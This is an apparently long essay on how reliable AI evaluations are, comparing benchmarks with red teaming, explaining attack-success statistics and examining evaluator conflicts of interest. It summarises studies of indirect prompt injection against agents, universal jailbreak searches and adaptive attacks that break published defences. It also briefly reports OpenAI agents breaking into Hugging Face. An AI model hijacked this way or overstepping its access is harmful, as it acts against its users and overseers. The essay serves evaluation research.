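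Changing the procedure made a bigger difference. When the judges compared two responses directly instead of grading each one, the limit for a single judge rose to 0.986 in a test with 11 systems. Direct comparison favored the response shown first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often in that position, which an evaluator can correct for by showing each pair in both orders. Proponents of the procedural view can point out that the procedure determined how reliable the scores were. Opponents can answer that the systems were still the main source of differences under a good procedure, which is a reason to fix bad tests rather than doubt scores in general.

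The system's share of the variance depends on how far apart the compared systems are in ability, as does agreement between benchmarks. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the system accounted for 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four sets of questions. The procedural view is therefore strongest for models of similar ability, which are the ones buyers are most likely to choose between. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance lies before deciding how many questions, prompt wordings and repeats to use.

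### What benchmark builders do in practice

Bean and colleagues conducted the largest review of these problems. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly irrelevant papers, leaving 522. Then 29 experts examined these by hand and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered questions about the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

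About 78% of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a reference answer, so results across much of the field may partly reflect the scoring method. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 35% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is the most obvious check of convergent validity.

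These counts also depend on a procedure. One primary reviewer coded each paper. Second reviewers coded a sample of 46, and their agreement with the primary reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at one of these conferences. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, but the finding that nearly every paper had some weakness seems reliable.

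Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon precisely, keep unrelated skills such as output formatting from affecting the score, choose tasks that represent the whole domain, and state the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics to compare models, study models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Tasks taken from an exam may not represent the whole domain. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from such an exam wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

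The review examines GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and finds it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but problematic when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

### Whether flawed tests can still support decisions

People often choose models using flawed benchmarks, and many are happy with their choice. Wallach and colleagues consider the objection that current evaluations "kind of work", and answer that this is no longer enough as AI spreads into more parts of life. That answer is weak for a company whose preferred benchmark has predicted the company's own results well for two years.

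*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reply, though it concedes a good deal. It draws on Cronbach and the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1955 that researchers can't validate a test itself, only a rule for drawing conclusions from its scores. If a model solves most problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, but poor evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

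An imperfect test can justify a decision that needs only a modest claim. If Olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, evaluators can use them for that purpose without settling what "mathematical reasoning" is. Claims about reasoning itself need more evidence, including evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. In the harmfulness example, Team A's refusal counter might work well for checking whether an update has made a model refuse less often, but it would be a bad basis for deciding whether the model is safe to release.

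Researchers who accept this still disagree about how much theory an evaluator needs. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that a construct gets its meaning from a web of tested relations with other constructs and observations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) replies in effect that even a well-supported claim about capability doesn't justify applying a benchmark result in practice, and that evaluators can test the practical prediction directly. If the system and its job are stable, a record of good predictions is probably enough. But a new model might get the same score in a different way, and then it helps to know why the old predictions worked.

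Using the same procedure for every system would remove some disagreements between evaluations. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines attack success rates in red teaming, argues that a shared procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. If testers write 100 jailbreaks against one model and then try them on another, the second model may resist nearly all of them because its weaknesses are different, and it would then look safer than it is.

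## The view that different methods answer different questions

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no dangerous answers on a 500-item safety benchmark, and a red team then gets several out of it within a week. People who hold this view see no conflict between the two results. A benchmark estimates the average failure rate on a certain kind of input, while red teaming is closer to a test of the worst case. A system can have a very good average and a very bad worst case, so the two methods should often give different results even when both are done well.

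### How both results can be true

If a system fails with probability p on each of n independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of failing on each attempt. On a 500-item benchmark, the chance of no failures is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the developer will more often than not report a clean result. Over 5,000 attempts on the same system, the chance of at least one failure is more than 99%. If the system handled a million such requests a day, it would fail about 1,000 times.

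This calculation treats red teaming as a bigger benchmark, but red teamers also learn as they go. If they find a type of request on which the system fails 10% of the time, another 50 requests of that type give them a better than 99% chance of at least one failure.

Real failures also tend to cluster. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents read, such as emails and web pages. The most resistant of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts. If attempts and failures had fallen evenly across the 37 harmful behaviours participants were trying to cause, about 30 should have occurred at least once, but only 13 did. Participants may have tried some behaviours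 more than others, but the gap suggests that the model had particular weaknesses rather than a small, uniform chance of failing. Repeating a benchmark that doesn't test for those weaknesses won't reveal them.

### What each result can establish

One confirmed success by a red team disproves the claim that a system never does something, or that its safeguards always prevent it. But it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would run into the failure.

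A search that finds no failures supports a claim of safety only in proportion to the effort and skill behind it. If n random attempts produce no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean result on 500 items therefore rules out failure rates above 0.6%, which is six times the rate in the example. Ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the sample sizes needed for several kinds of claim. Under its assumptions, a clean result that shifts belief toward safety by a factor of two requires 138 tests at the highest of four harm rates and 138,629 at the lowest. In one example, a laboratory is concerned about a harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000, but its benchmark supports only an upper bound of 1 in 174 (about what 520 clean attempts would justify). The paper recommends publishing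 that bound rather than reporting that no harmful outputs were observed. Even the bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested, because a model may refuse one wording of a request and comply with another that means the same thing.

There is no such formula for skill, but researchers can estimate what a given kind of search costs. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four models in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. A random search over combinations of known techniques would cost an attacker about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*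 (2026), estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000, and adds that this is "not a certificate of safety".

The last point matters because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. We therefore can't use their lower bound to infer the cost for someone who uses those methods.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to extend an average-case test toward the worst case without searching for failures. The researchers estimate how likely each test query is to produce a given bad behaviour, measure how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries, and extrapolate to the scale of actual use. A developer could then use a much smaller test to forecast behaviour over billions of queries. But the method assumes that future queries will resemble the tested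 ones, which is reasonable for ordinary users and much less so for attackers.

### Fixed tests and attacks on the same systems

The view predicts that the same system will look worse under attack than on a fixed test, and the evidence for this is strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

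The original figures may have been correct, because a defence can stop 98% of the attacks on a list and almost none of the attacks that someone designs to get around it. The mistake was to present success against the list as evidence of robustness. But Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken but not how little computing power would be enough.

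MLCommons, an industry consortium, kept more of the procedure constant. In *AILuminate Security* (2025), Goel, Parrish and colleagues gave 39 language models the same hazardous requests with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and used the same automated judge for both. The average share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1% with the jailbreaks. On a five-grade scale, 35 of the 39 models dropped by at least one grade, and none scored better under attack.

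These results concern the size of failure rates, and the evidence on rankings is less favourable to the view. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares a ranking based on nine fixed safety tests with one from a dynamic benchmark, a form of red teaming that generates new adversarial prompts. The rank correlation was −0.04, and models moved by about seven places on average. But only some of the nine tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, as the dynamic benchmark did. When the researchers used only those tests, the correlation rose to 0.85, so most of the apparent disagreement between methods came from differences in what the tests measured.

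Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, also found that models ranked similarly across tests but that score levels differed. They scored 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, acceptance of human oversight and resistance to attack. A single component accounted for 60% of the variance, which is evidence against needing a separate ranking for each test. However, one judge model scored every scenario, which may have inflated the agreement. Resistance to attack was the weakest of six categories for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first overall, scored 4.88 out of 5 for responding safely to harmful requests but 4.03 for resistance to attack.

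A buyer can probably use a cheap, fixed refusal test to pick the more resistant of two clearly different models, but a regulator can't use it to check that attackers will succeed less than 1% of the time.

### Human and automated red teams

Red teams also differ from one another, and studies reach different conclusions about whether people or programs are better at red teaming. Nasr and colleagues gave both the same set of scenarios. A fixed attack never succeeded, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human participants broke every scenario. However, the competition had more than 500 participants, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. The group found failures that the program missed, but this doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

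*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. Across 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 public challenges, automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. The study measured success for each user on each challenge, so having many manual users did not in itself raise the manual success rate.

This comparison has a flaw in the other direction. Users chose their own approach, and those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined. The researchers also classified sessions partly by the number of requests. Their initial rules classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who tried a few prompts and gave up pulled down the manual rate. Challenges on which someone combined both approaches counted as automated. The two studies are consistent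 with the simple explanation that whoever makes more attempts finds more failures.

Effort doesn't explain everything. *AIRTBench* (2025) compared AI agents with human users on challenges of this kind. It reports that the agents took minutes where people took hours, but that some of the hardest challenges were not solved by any agent, including two that took people more than 2,000 hours on average. A program that had solved all the easier challenges would have made the remaining ones look more secure than they were.

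Timm and colleagues tested what expertise adds when experts and programs draw on the same techniques. Random search produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 from 1,000 candidates, while expert-guided combinations produced 385 from 500. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Yet across the ten combinations of model and subject area, the two approaches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the experts mostly exploited the same weaknesses more successfully. Experts free to invent their own techniques might have found different weaknesses.

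### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

The phrase "attack success rate" can refer to several quantities. *Comparison requires valid measurement* discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one against the same model. The researchers generated one response to each harmful request with the older method but 392 with the new one, and in effect counted the new method as successful if any of the 392 was harmful. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

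The number of attempts can matter more than the sophistication of the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that when 160 unaltered requests were each put to an older Meta model 50 times, 83% succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, but most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

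Failure rates in public competitions depend heavily on whether they are calculated per attempt or per target behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest competition in this group, which drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Only about 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%, but every model eventually failed on every target behaviour.

| Results | Share of attempts that succeeded | Share of larger units with at least one success |
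|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, all models | 3% | 100% of behaviours |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 100% of behaviours |
| Dziemian and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 35% of behaviours |
| Mulla and colleagues, all challenges | 2% | 49% of user-challenge pairs |

Both columns are accurate. A headline writer could describe the first competition's models as resisting 97% of attempts or as failing every test.

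The choice of attacks has a similar effect. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks and ran them again on all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 still did best, failing 2.5% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had easily been the worst in the live competition, did better than two other models. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44–81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus, so a test using only those attacks would have found no failures in Opus.

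The choice of harmful requests also matters. In the study of 17 jailbreak methods, one category supposedly contained requests for political activities that OpenAI prohibited, and the highest success rate in it was above 80%. The researchers who re-examined its ten requests judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. Answering those two would have been helpful, but the study would have counted both answers as successful attacks.

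Studies define and detect success differently. Dziemian and colleagues counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply also met certain conditions, such as giving the user no sign of what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, so the success rate of attacks on it would have been nearly twice as high without those conditions.

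Even an agreed definition leaves room for error by the judge, in the form of missed successes and false alarms. If a judge correctly flags a share T of true successes and wrongly flags a share F of failed attacks, the expected success rate is

T × a + F × (1 − a)

where a is the true rate. This creates a problem for the results from MLCommons. Goel and colleagues report that their judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe responses in a check that used attack prompts. With that value of F, the judge would flag at least 29.7% of responses even if every model were perfectly safe. But it flagged only 20.1% of the responses to plain requests, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there. Some of the 20-point drop in safety under attack may therefore come from the judge making more mistakes, not from the models behaving worse.

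### When disagreement counts against a test

Critics can object that "different questions" could excuse any contradiction between results, which would make the view useless. A developer whose model does well on a benchmark but badly under red teaming can say that the two measured different things, and a red team that finds no problems in a model that fails a benchmark can say the same.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing success rates. First, the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, which depends on the harmful goals, the attacker's resources, the definition of success and the way attempts are combined into a rate. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. These conditions suggest that disagreement counts against a test when two tests are meant to estimate the same quantity for the same version of a system,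 but their results differ by more than chance allows. At least one of the tests must then be failing the second condition.

Chance alone can produce a surprisingly large gap between two evaluations. For example, evaluators might draw two 500-item samples from the same pool and find no failures in the first and five in the second. If the true failure rate is the same for both, all five failures will land in one sample about one time in 16. That result is suspicious but far from conclusive, whereas twenty failures against none would be a clear contradiction.

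The view also rules out a worst case that is better than the average for the same system and definition of failure. If 5% of ordinary requests produce a failure, a competent red team should be able to find one, since it can try ordinary requests too. A red team that reports none has either searched poorly or used a different definition.

A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology seems at first to show this forbidden pattern. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe how the pilot tested simple applications using fixed prompts, red teaming and ordinary users. NIST (2025) published risk scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications. Red teaming gave higher scores than the fixed prompts for a travel planner (2.88 against 0.72) and an application meant to avoid television spoilers (3.55 against 2.29), but a much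 lower score for a meal planner (3.39 against 6.30).

The meal planner's result doesn't refute the view, because the red-teaming score combined ratings across many conversations rather than measuring the worst one. The fixed test also had only eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs, and several added awkward requirements such as a nut allergy. But this explanation came after the results, which is what the critics complain about. The grouping of the refusal tests in *SSP-Bench* also came after the results. It was reasonable, since those tests measure what the dynamic benchmark measures, but an analyst who can regroup nine tests after seeing the scores has a good chance of finding a subset that agrees. The claim that two tests measure different things is much more convincing when evaluators write it down before running them.

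## The view that the evaluator's interests shape the result

According to the fourth view, the people who decide which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what to release usually have a stake in the outcome, and that stake is a better guide to the likely result than whether they used a benchmark or a red team. Writing down a prediction before a test stops analysts from explaining the result away, but someone still has to make these decisions and can leave the result unpublished.

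This view overlaps with the procedural view, since interests can only affect a score through the procedure. Unlike the procedural view, it also predicts whether the evaluator's choices will raise or lower a score. A developer's results should look high for abilities it sells and low for abilities that would require it to add expensive safeguards.

This pattern is well documented in medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed research on drug and device studies and found that studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. The usual measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

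### What developers choose to publish

The simplest way for developers to influence what the public knows about their models is to leave things out. Reuel and colleagues compared what developers and outsiders report about seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of content moderators. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it was declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. In interviews, developers indicated that they give such disclosures low priority unless they help with sales or legal compliance.

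Some of the gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They collected developers' release reports whether or not the reports discussed social impacts, but they found outside papers by searching for those topics and kept only the peer-reviewed ones, so outside work was almost bound to look more thorough. The decline in developers' own reporting is harder to explain this way, because that comparison involves only developers.

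Developers can also leave out uncertainty. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. The private version also put the central estimate just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the report added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement matched the company's best guess, but readers could not tell how close that guess was to two.

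### Private attempts before a public score

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operators use the votes to rank the models. In April 2025, Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had taken second place, but the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released came 32nd when the operators added it.

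*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had privately tested many model variants on Arena and could then publish whichever one did best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's votes, while 83 open-weight models had received about 30% between them. These data are useful for training. In one experiment, adding a large share of Arena data to a model's training mix raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

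Picking the best of many attempts raises a score even if all the attempts are equally good. If N identical models each get a rating with a random error of standard deviation s, the highest rating will on average exceed the true one by

s × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got ratings 17 points apart, with four other models ranked between them. If that gap is typical, s is about 15 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 30 points by luck. That is a small advantage, equivalent to winning 54% of votes against an equal opponent, but it can be worth several places where models are close together.

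The operators replied that any developer could submit as many models as it liked, and that they published a score only for the model a company released. They also objected that the researchers' simulation treated the top-scoring variant as lucky when it might be better than the others.

The last point is partly right. The gain from luck disappears if the published score uses only votes cast after the company has picked its variant. A real difference between variants remains, but it may be in how well they please Arena's voters, which isn't what most buyers want to know. Luck of about 30 points can't explain a drop from second to 32nd place, so Meta's experimental version probably did suit the voters better. Several of the study's authors had an interest in the result too, since they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

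After the Llama 4 episode, the operators said that Meta's reading of their rules was not what they expected from developers, and they revised the rules. The site began as an academic project, but in 2025 the operators turned it into a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to the developers they rank. This gives them a new reason to keep large developers happy, though it doesn't show that a customer has ever bought a better rank.

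### Weak tests of dangerous abilities

Developers try to get high scores on coding benchmarks, but a high score on a test of biological weapons knowledge may mean delaying a release or paying for stronger safeguards. A company that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, for example by giving the model fewer tools, allowing only one attempt or failing to notice that the model was formatting its answers wrongly.

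Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, collected examples from that period:

| Test | Developer's first figure | Later or outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 (METR) |
| A Meta model on one set of cybersecurity tests | 5% | 100% (other researchers) |
| A Google DeepMind model on AI research tasks | about 0.15 | about 0.72 (DeepMind, allowing several attempts) |

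All three gaps are in the direction the view predicts. The DeepMind figures also illustrate how a few extra attempts can produce a large gap. If 0.15 were the success rate of a single attempt and attempts were independent, eight attempts would raise it to 1 − 0.85^8 = 0.73.

But Stein-Perlman describes the examples as cherry-picked, because there was too little public information for a systematic study. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. DeepMind corrected its own figure, which a company trying to hide an ability would be unlikely to do. Poor elicitation also lowers scores when nobody intends it to, because good elicitation takes work. The examples show that developers were underestimating their models, but not why.

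Stein-Perlman also complains that companies don't explain how to interpret their results, a problem whatever their motives. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, but concluded that the model fell short of its "high" risk threshold without explaining what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. If a company doesn't say in advance which result would count as dangerous, it can interpret almost any result as safe.

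These reports date from 2025, and practice has since improved in some respects. For example, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6's capabilities at maximum reasoning effort, which removes one source of underestimation.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The evidence so far can't separate the effect of evaluators' interests from the effect of carelessness. To do that, someone would have to change evaluators' incentives at random and keep everything else the same. Economists have done this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

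Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to reform this system for two years at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. These plants were assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent technical staff repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

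Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Repeat measurements put the figure at 59%, so at least 52% of plants had received a false pass. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. The reform made auditors about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform didn't work merely by bringing in more honest firms. Plants in the reformed group responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cuts at the dirtiest plants.

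The old and new auditors measured the same pollutants with the same kind of instruments, but they differed in who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. This strongly supports the view that incentives can matter more than method. Because the reform combined several changes, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

The result may not apply to AI, for several reasons. A particulate reading has a true value that a second engineer can measure, and the law set the limit. Nobody can repeat a measurement of whether a model is "safe" in the same way, and a second evaluator who gets a different answer may have used a different definition. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, but only a few companies build frontier models and few outside organisations can assess them. Random assignment would therefore often mean choosing between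 two or three candidates who all know the company already. The plants also faced a regulator with the power to punish them, so an honest report could lead to penalties.

The finding about repeat measurements may apply best to AI evaluation. A second team could rerun a random sample of a developer's or auditor's tests on the same model with the same scoring rule. This would catch misreported results and some kinds of weak elicitation, though it would not settle whether the tests were good.

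The experiment is also relevant to a disagreement among evaluators about payment. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in established industries, while METR refuses payment from AI companies. The results from Gujarat suggest that paid auditors can report honestly if the audited company doesn't control their fees.

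Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. In the same announcement, Anthropic said the money ought to come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither source exists yet. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need independence, among other things, and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

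### The dispute over METR

METR takes no fees, so it avoids the most obvious problem with the audits in Gujarat, where firms paid their own auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the evaluators that AI companies should embed, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Critics replied that METR was too close to the companies for this role.

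Some of the facts come from METR itself. METR describes the free tokens (model use) it gets from companies as "significant", and it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this last disclosure and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges makes three other main objections:

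- Companies sell tokens for money, so accepting millions of dollars' worth of them is a financial tie.
- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

Gyges also traces money through intermediaries. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded a programme at the RAND Corporation that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

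Others raised narrower conflicts of interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports on METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined the board after the investigation had ended.

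Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. The forum's checklist includes a question on whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but the correct answer was still "No". The checklist also didn't reveal that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that covered OpenAI. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

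METR's defence is partly that it refuses companies' money and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an earlier appeal for donations, describes a looser rule, under which METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. It also said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR has also disclaimed some of the authority that critics say it lacks. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, says that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

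Many of the social ties have an innocent explanation, though they could still influence evaluators. METR needs people who understand how companies train frontier models, and most such people have worked at those companies or know others who do. An evaluator who avoided everyone with connections might be independent but unable to judge the evidence.

METR's findings are the best available evidence on whether an evaluator's interests shape its results. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR also publicised Anthropic's redactions to its autumn assessment. An evaluator entirely captured by Anthropic would probably have done neither. But a milder bias could still affect, for instance, how METR words a conclusion or which questions it leaves for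 next time, and a handful of critical reports can't rule that out. Most of METR's evaluations depend on a company's cooperation, so there are few done without it for comparison.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that actual influence matters, but so does whether the public can trust the evaluator. METR's own policy includes a similar test, in which staff are to imagine publishing every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. In the case of the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, many outsiders probably would.

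### Governments, and evaluators who gain from alarm

Public funding would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers, but governments have their own interests. In September 2025, a US government testing centre published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre belongs to the Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The findings may well have been correct, but a government has less reason to publicise the faults of its own country's leading models, especially if it needs the companies' consent to test them.

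Evaluators may also benefit from finding danger. Donors who worry about catastrophic risks fund much of the work on them, and frightening results attract more attention than dull ones. METR's *Updates* records that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Critics who suspect this motive sometimes target the same organisations that others consider too friendly to industry. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* accuses METR of presenting a sixty-year-old kind of failure as new, and recommends that evaluators commit, before they read the results, to what would change their minds.

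Commercial evaluators benefit when people distrust developers' tests of their own systems. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) say that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework" and propose independent evaluation by expert panels and automated judges. Several of these researchers work at Forum AI, which builds such evaluations, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, though it may be right.

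METR's conclusions on Sol were largely reassuring, and its mixed record is some evidence that it doesn't simply favor alarming findings. But it faces opposing pressures, because its donors may welcome warnings while the companies that give it access may not. There is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out, and outsiders can't easily tell which is stronger in a given report.

### The case for developers' own evaluations

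Defenders of self-evaluation point first to what developers know about their models. A developer has every version of its model, the training data and the records of how people use it. It can also spend far more on testing than most outsiders, as OpenAI did when it red-teamed the GPT-5.6 models. Reuel and colleagues concede that only developers can report authoritatively on some matters, such as where the training data came from and what the infrastructure cost. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

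The evidence is mixed on whether developers are also better at elicitation. They have better access, including to model variants that don't refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't help much unless they put in the effort. In the RE-Bench example, METR got more than twice Anthropic's score from the same model.

Reputation gives developers a reason to be honest, since a company caught exaggerating may lose customers' trust in its later claims. Some do publish bad news, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it disclosed six new safety incidents from its testing and proposed a public system for reporting such cases. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed this kind of transparency but told Curi that it rests only on the companies' goodwill. Reputation also discourages exaggeration only if outsiders can detect it. Meta's reputation suffered over its Llama 4 ranking because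 the released model was public and anyone could compare it with the version on the leaderboard. Outsiders can't check results this way when a company tests an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities.

Developers have a strong interest in privately knowing the truth about their models, because a company that misjudges its model's abilities will make bad decisions about products, security and research. The conflict of interest is therefore stronger over what a company publishes than over what it measures, and Anthropic's two versions of its August report fit that pattern. If this is generally true, an outsider who can read a company's internal results, and is free to say when the public account differs from them, may learn more than one who repeats the tests.

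## Whether benchmarks of the same property rank models alike

When a developer and an outsider publish different results, it is hard to tell whether their interests or their tests caused the difference. Having one research team run many benchmarks on the same models mostly removes this problem. The team still makes choices, but it applies the same ones to every model, so most of the remaining disagreement comes from the benchmarks.

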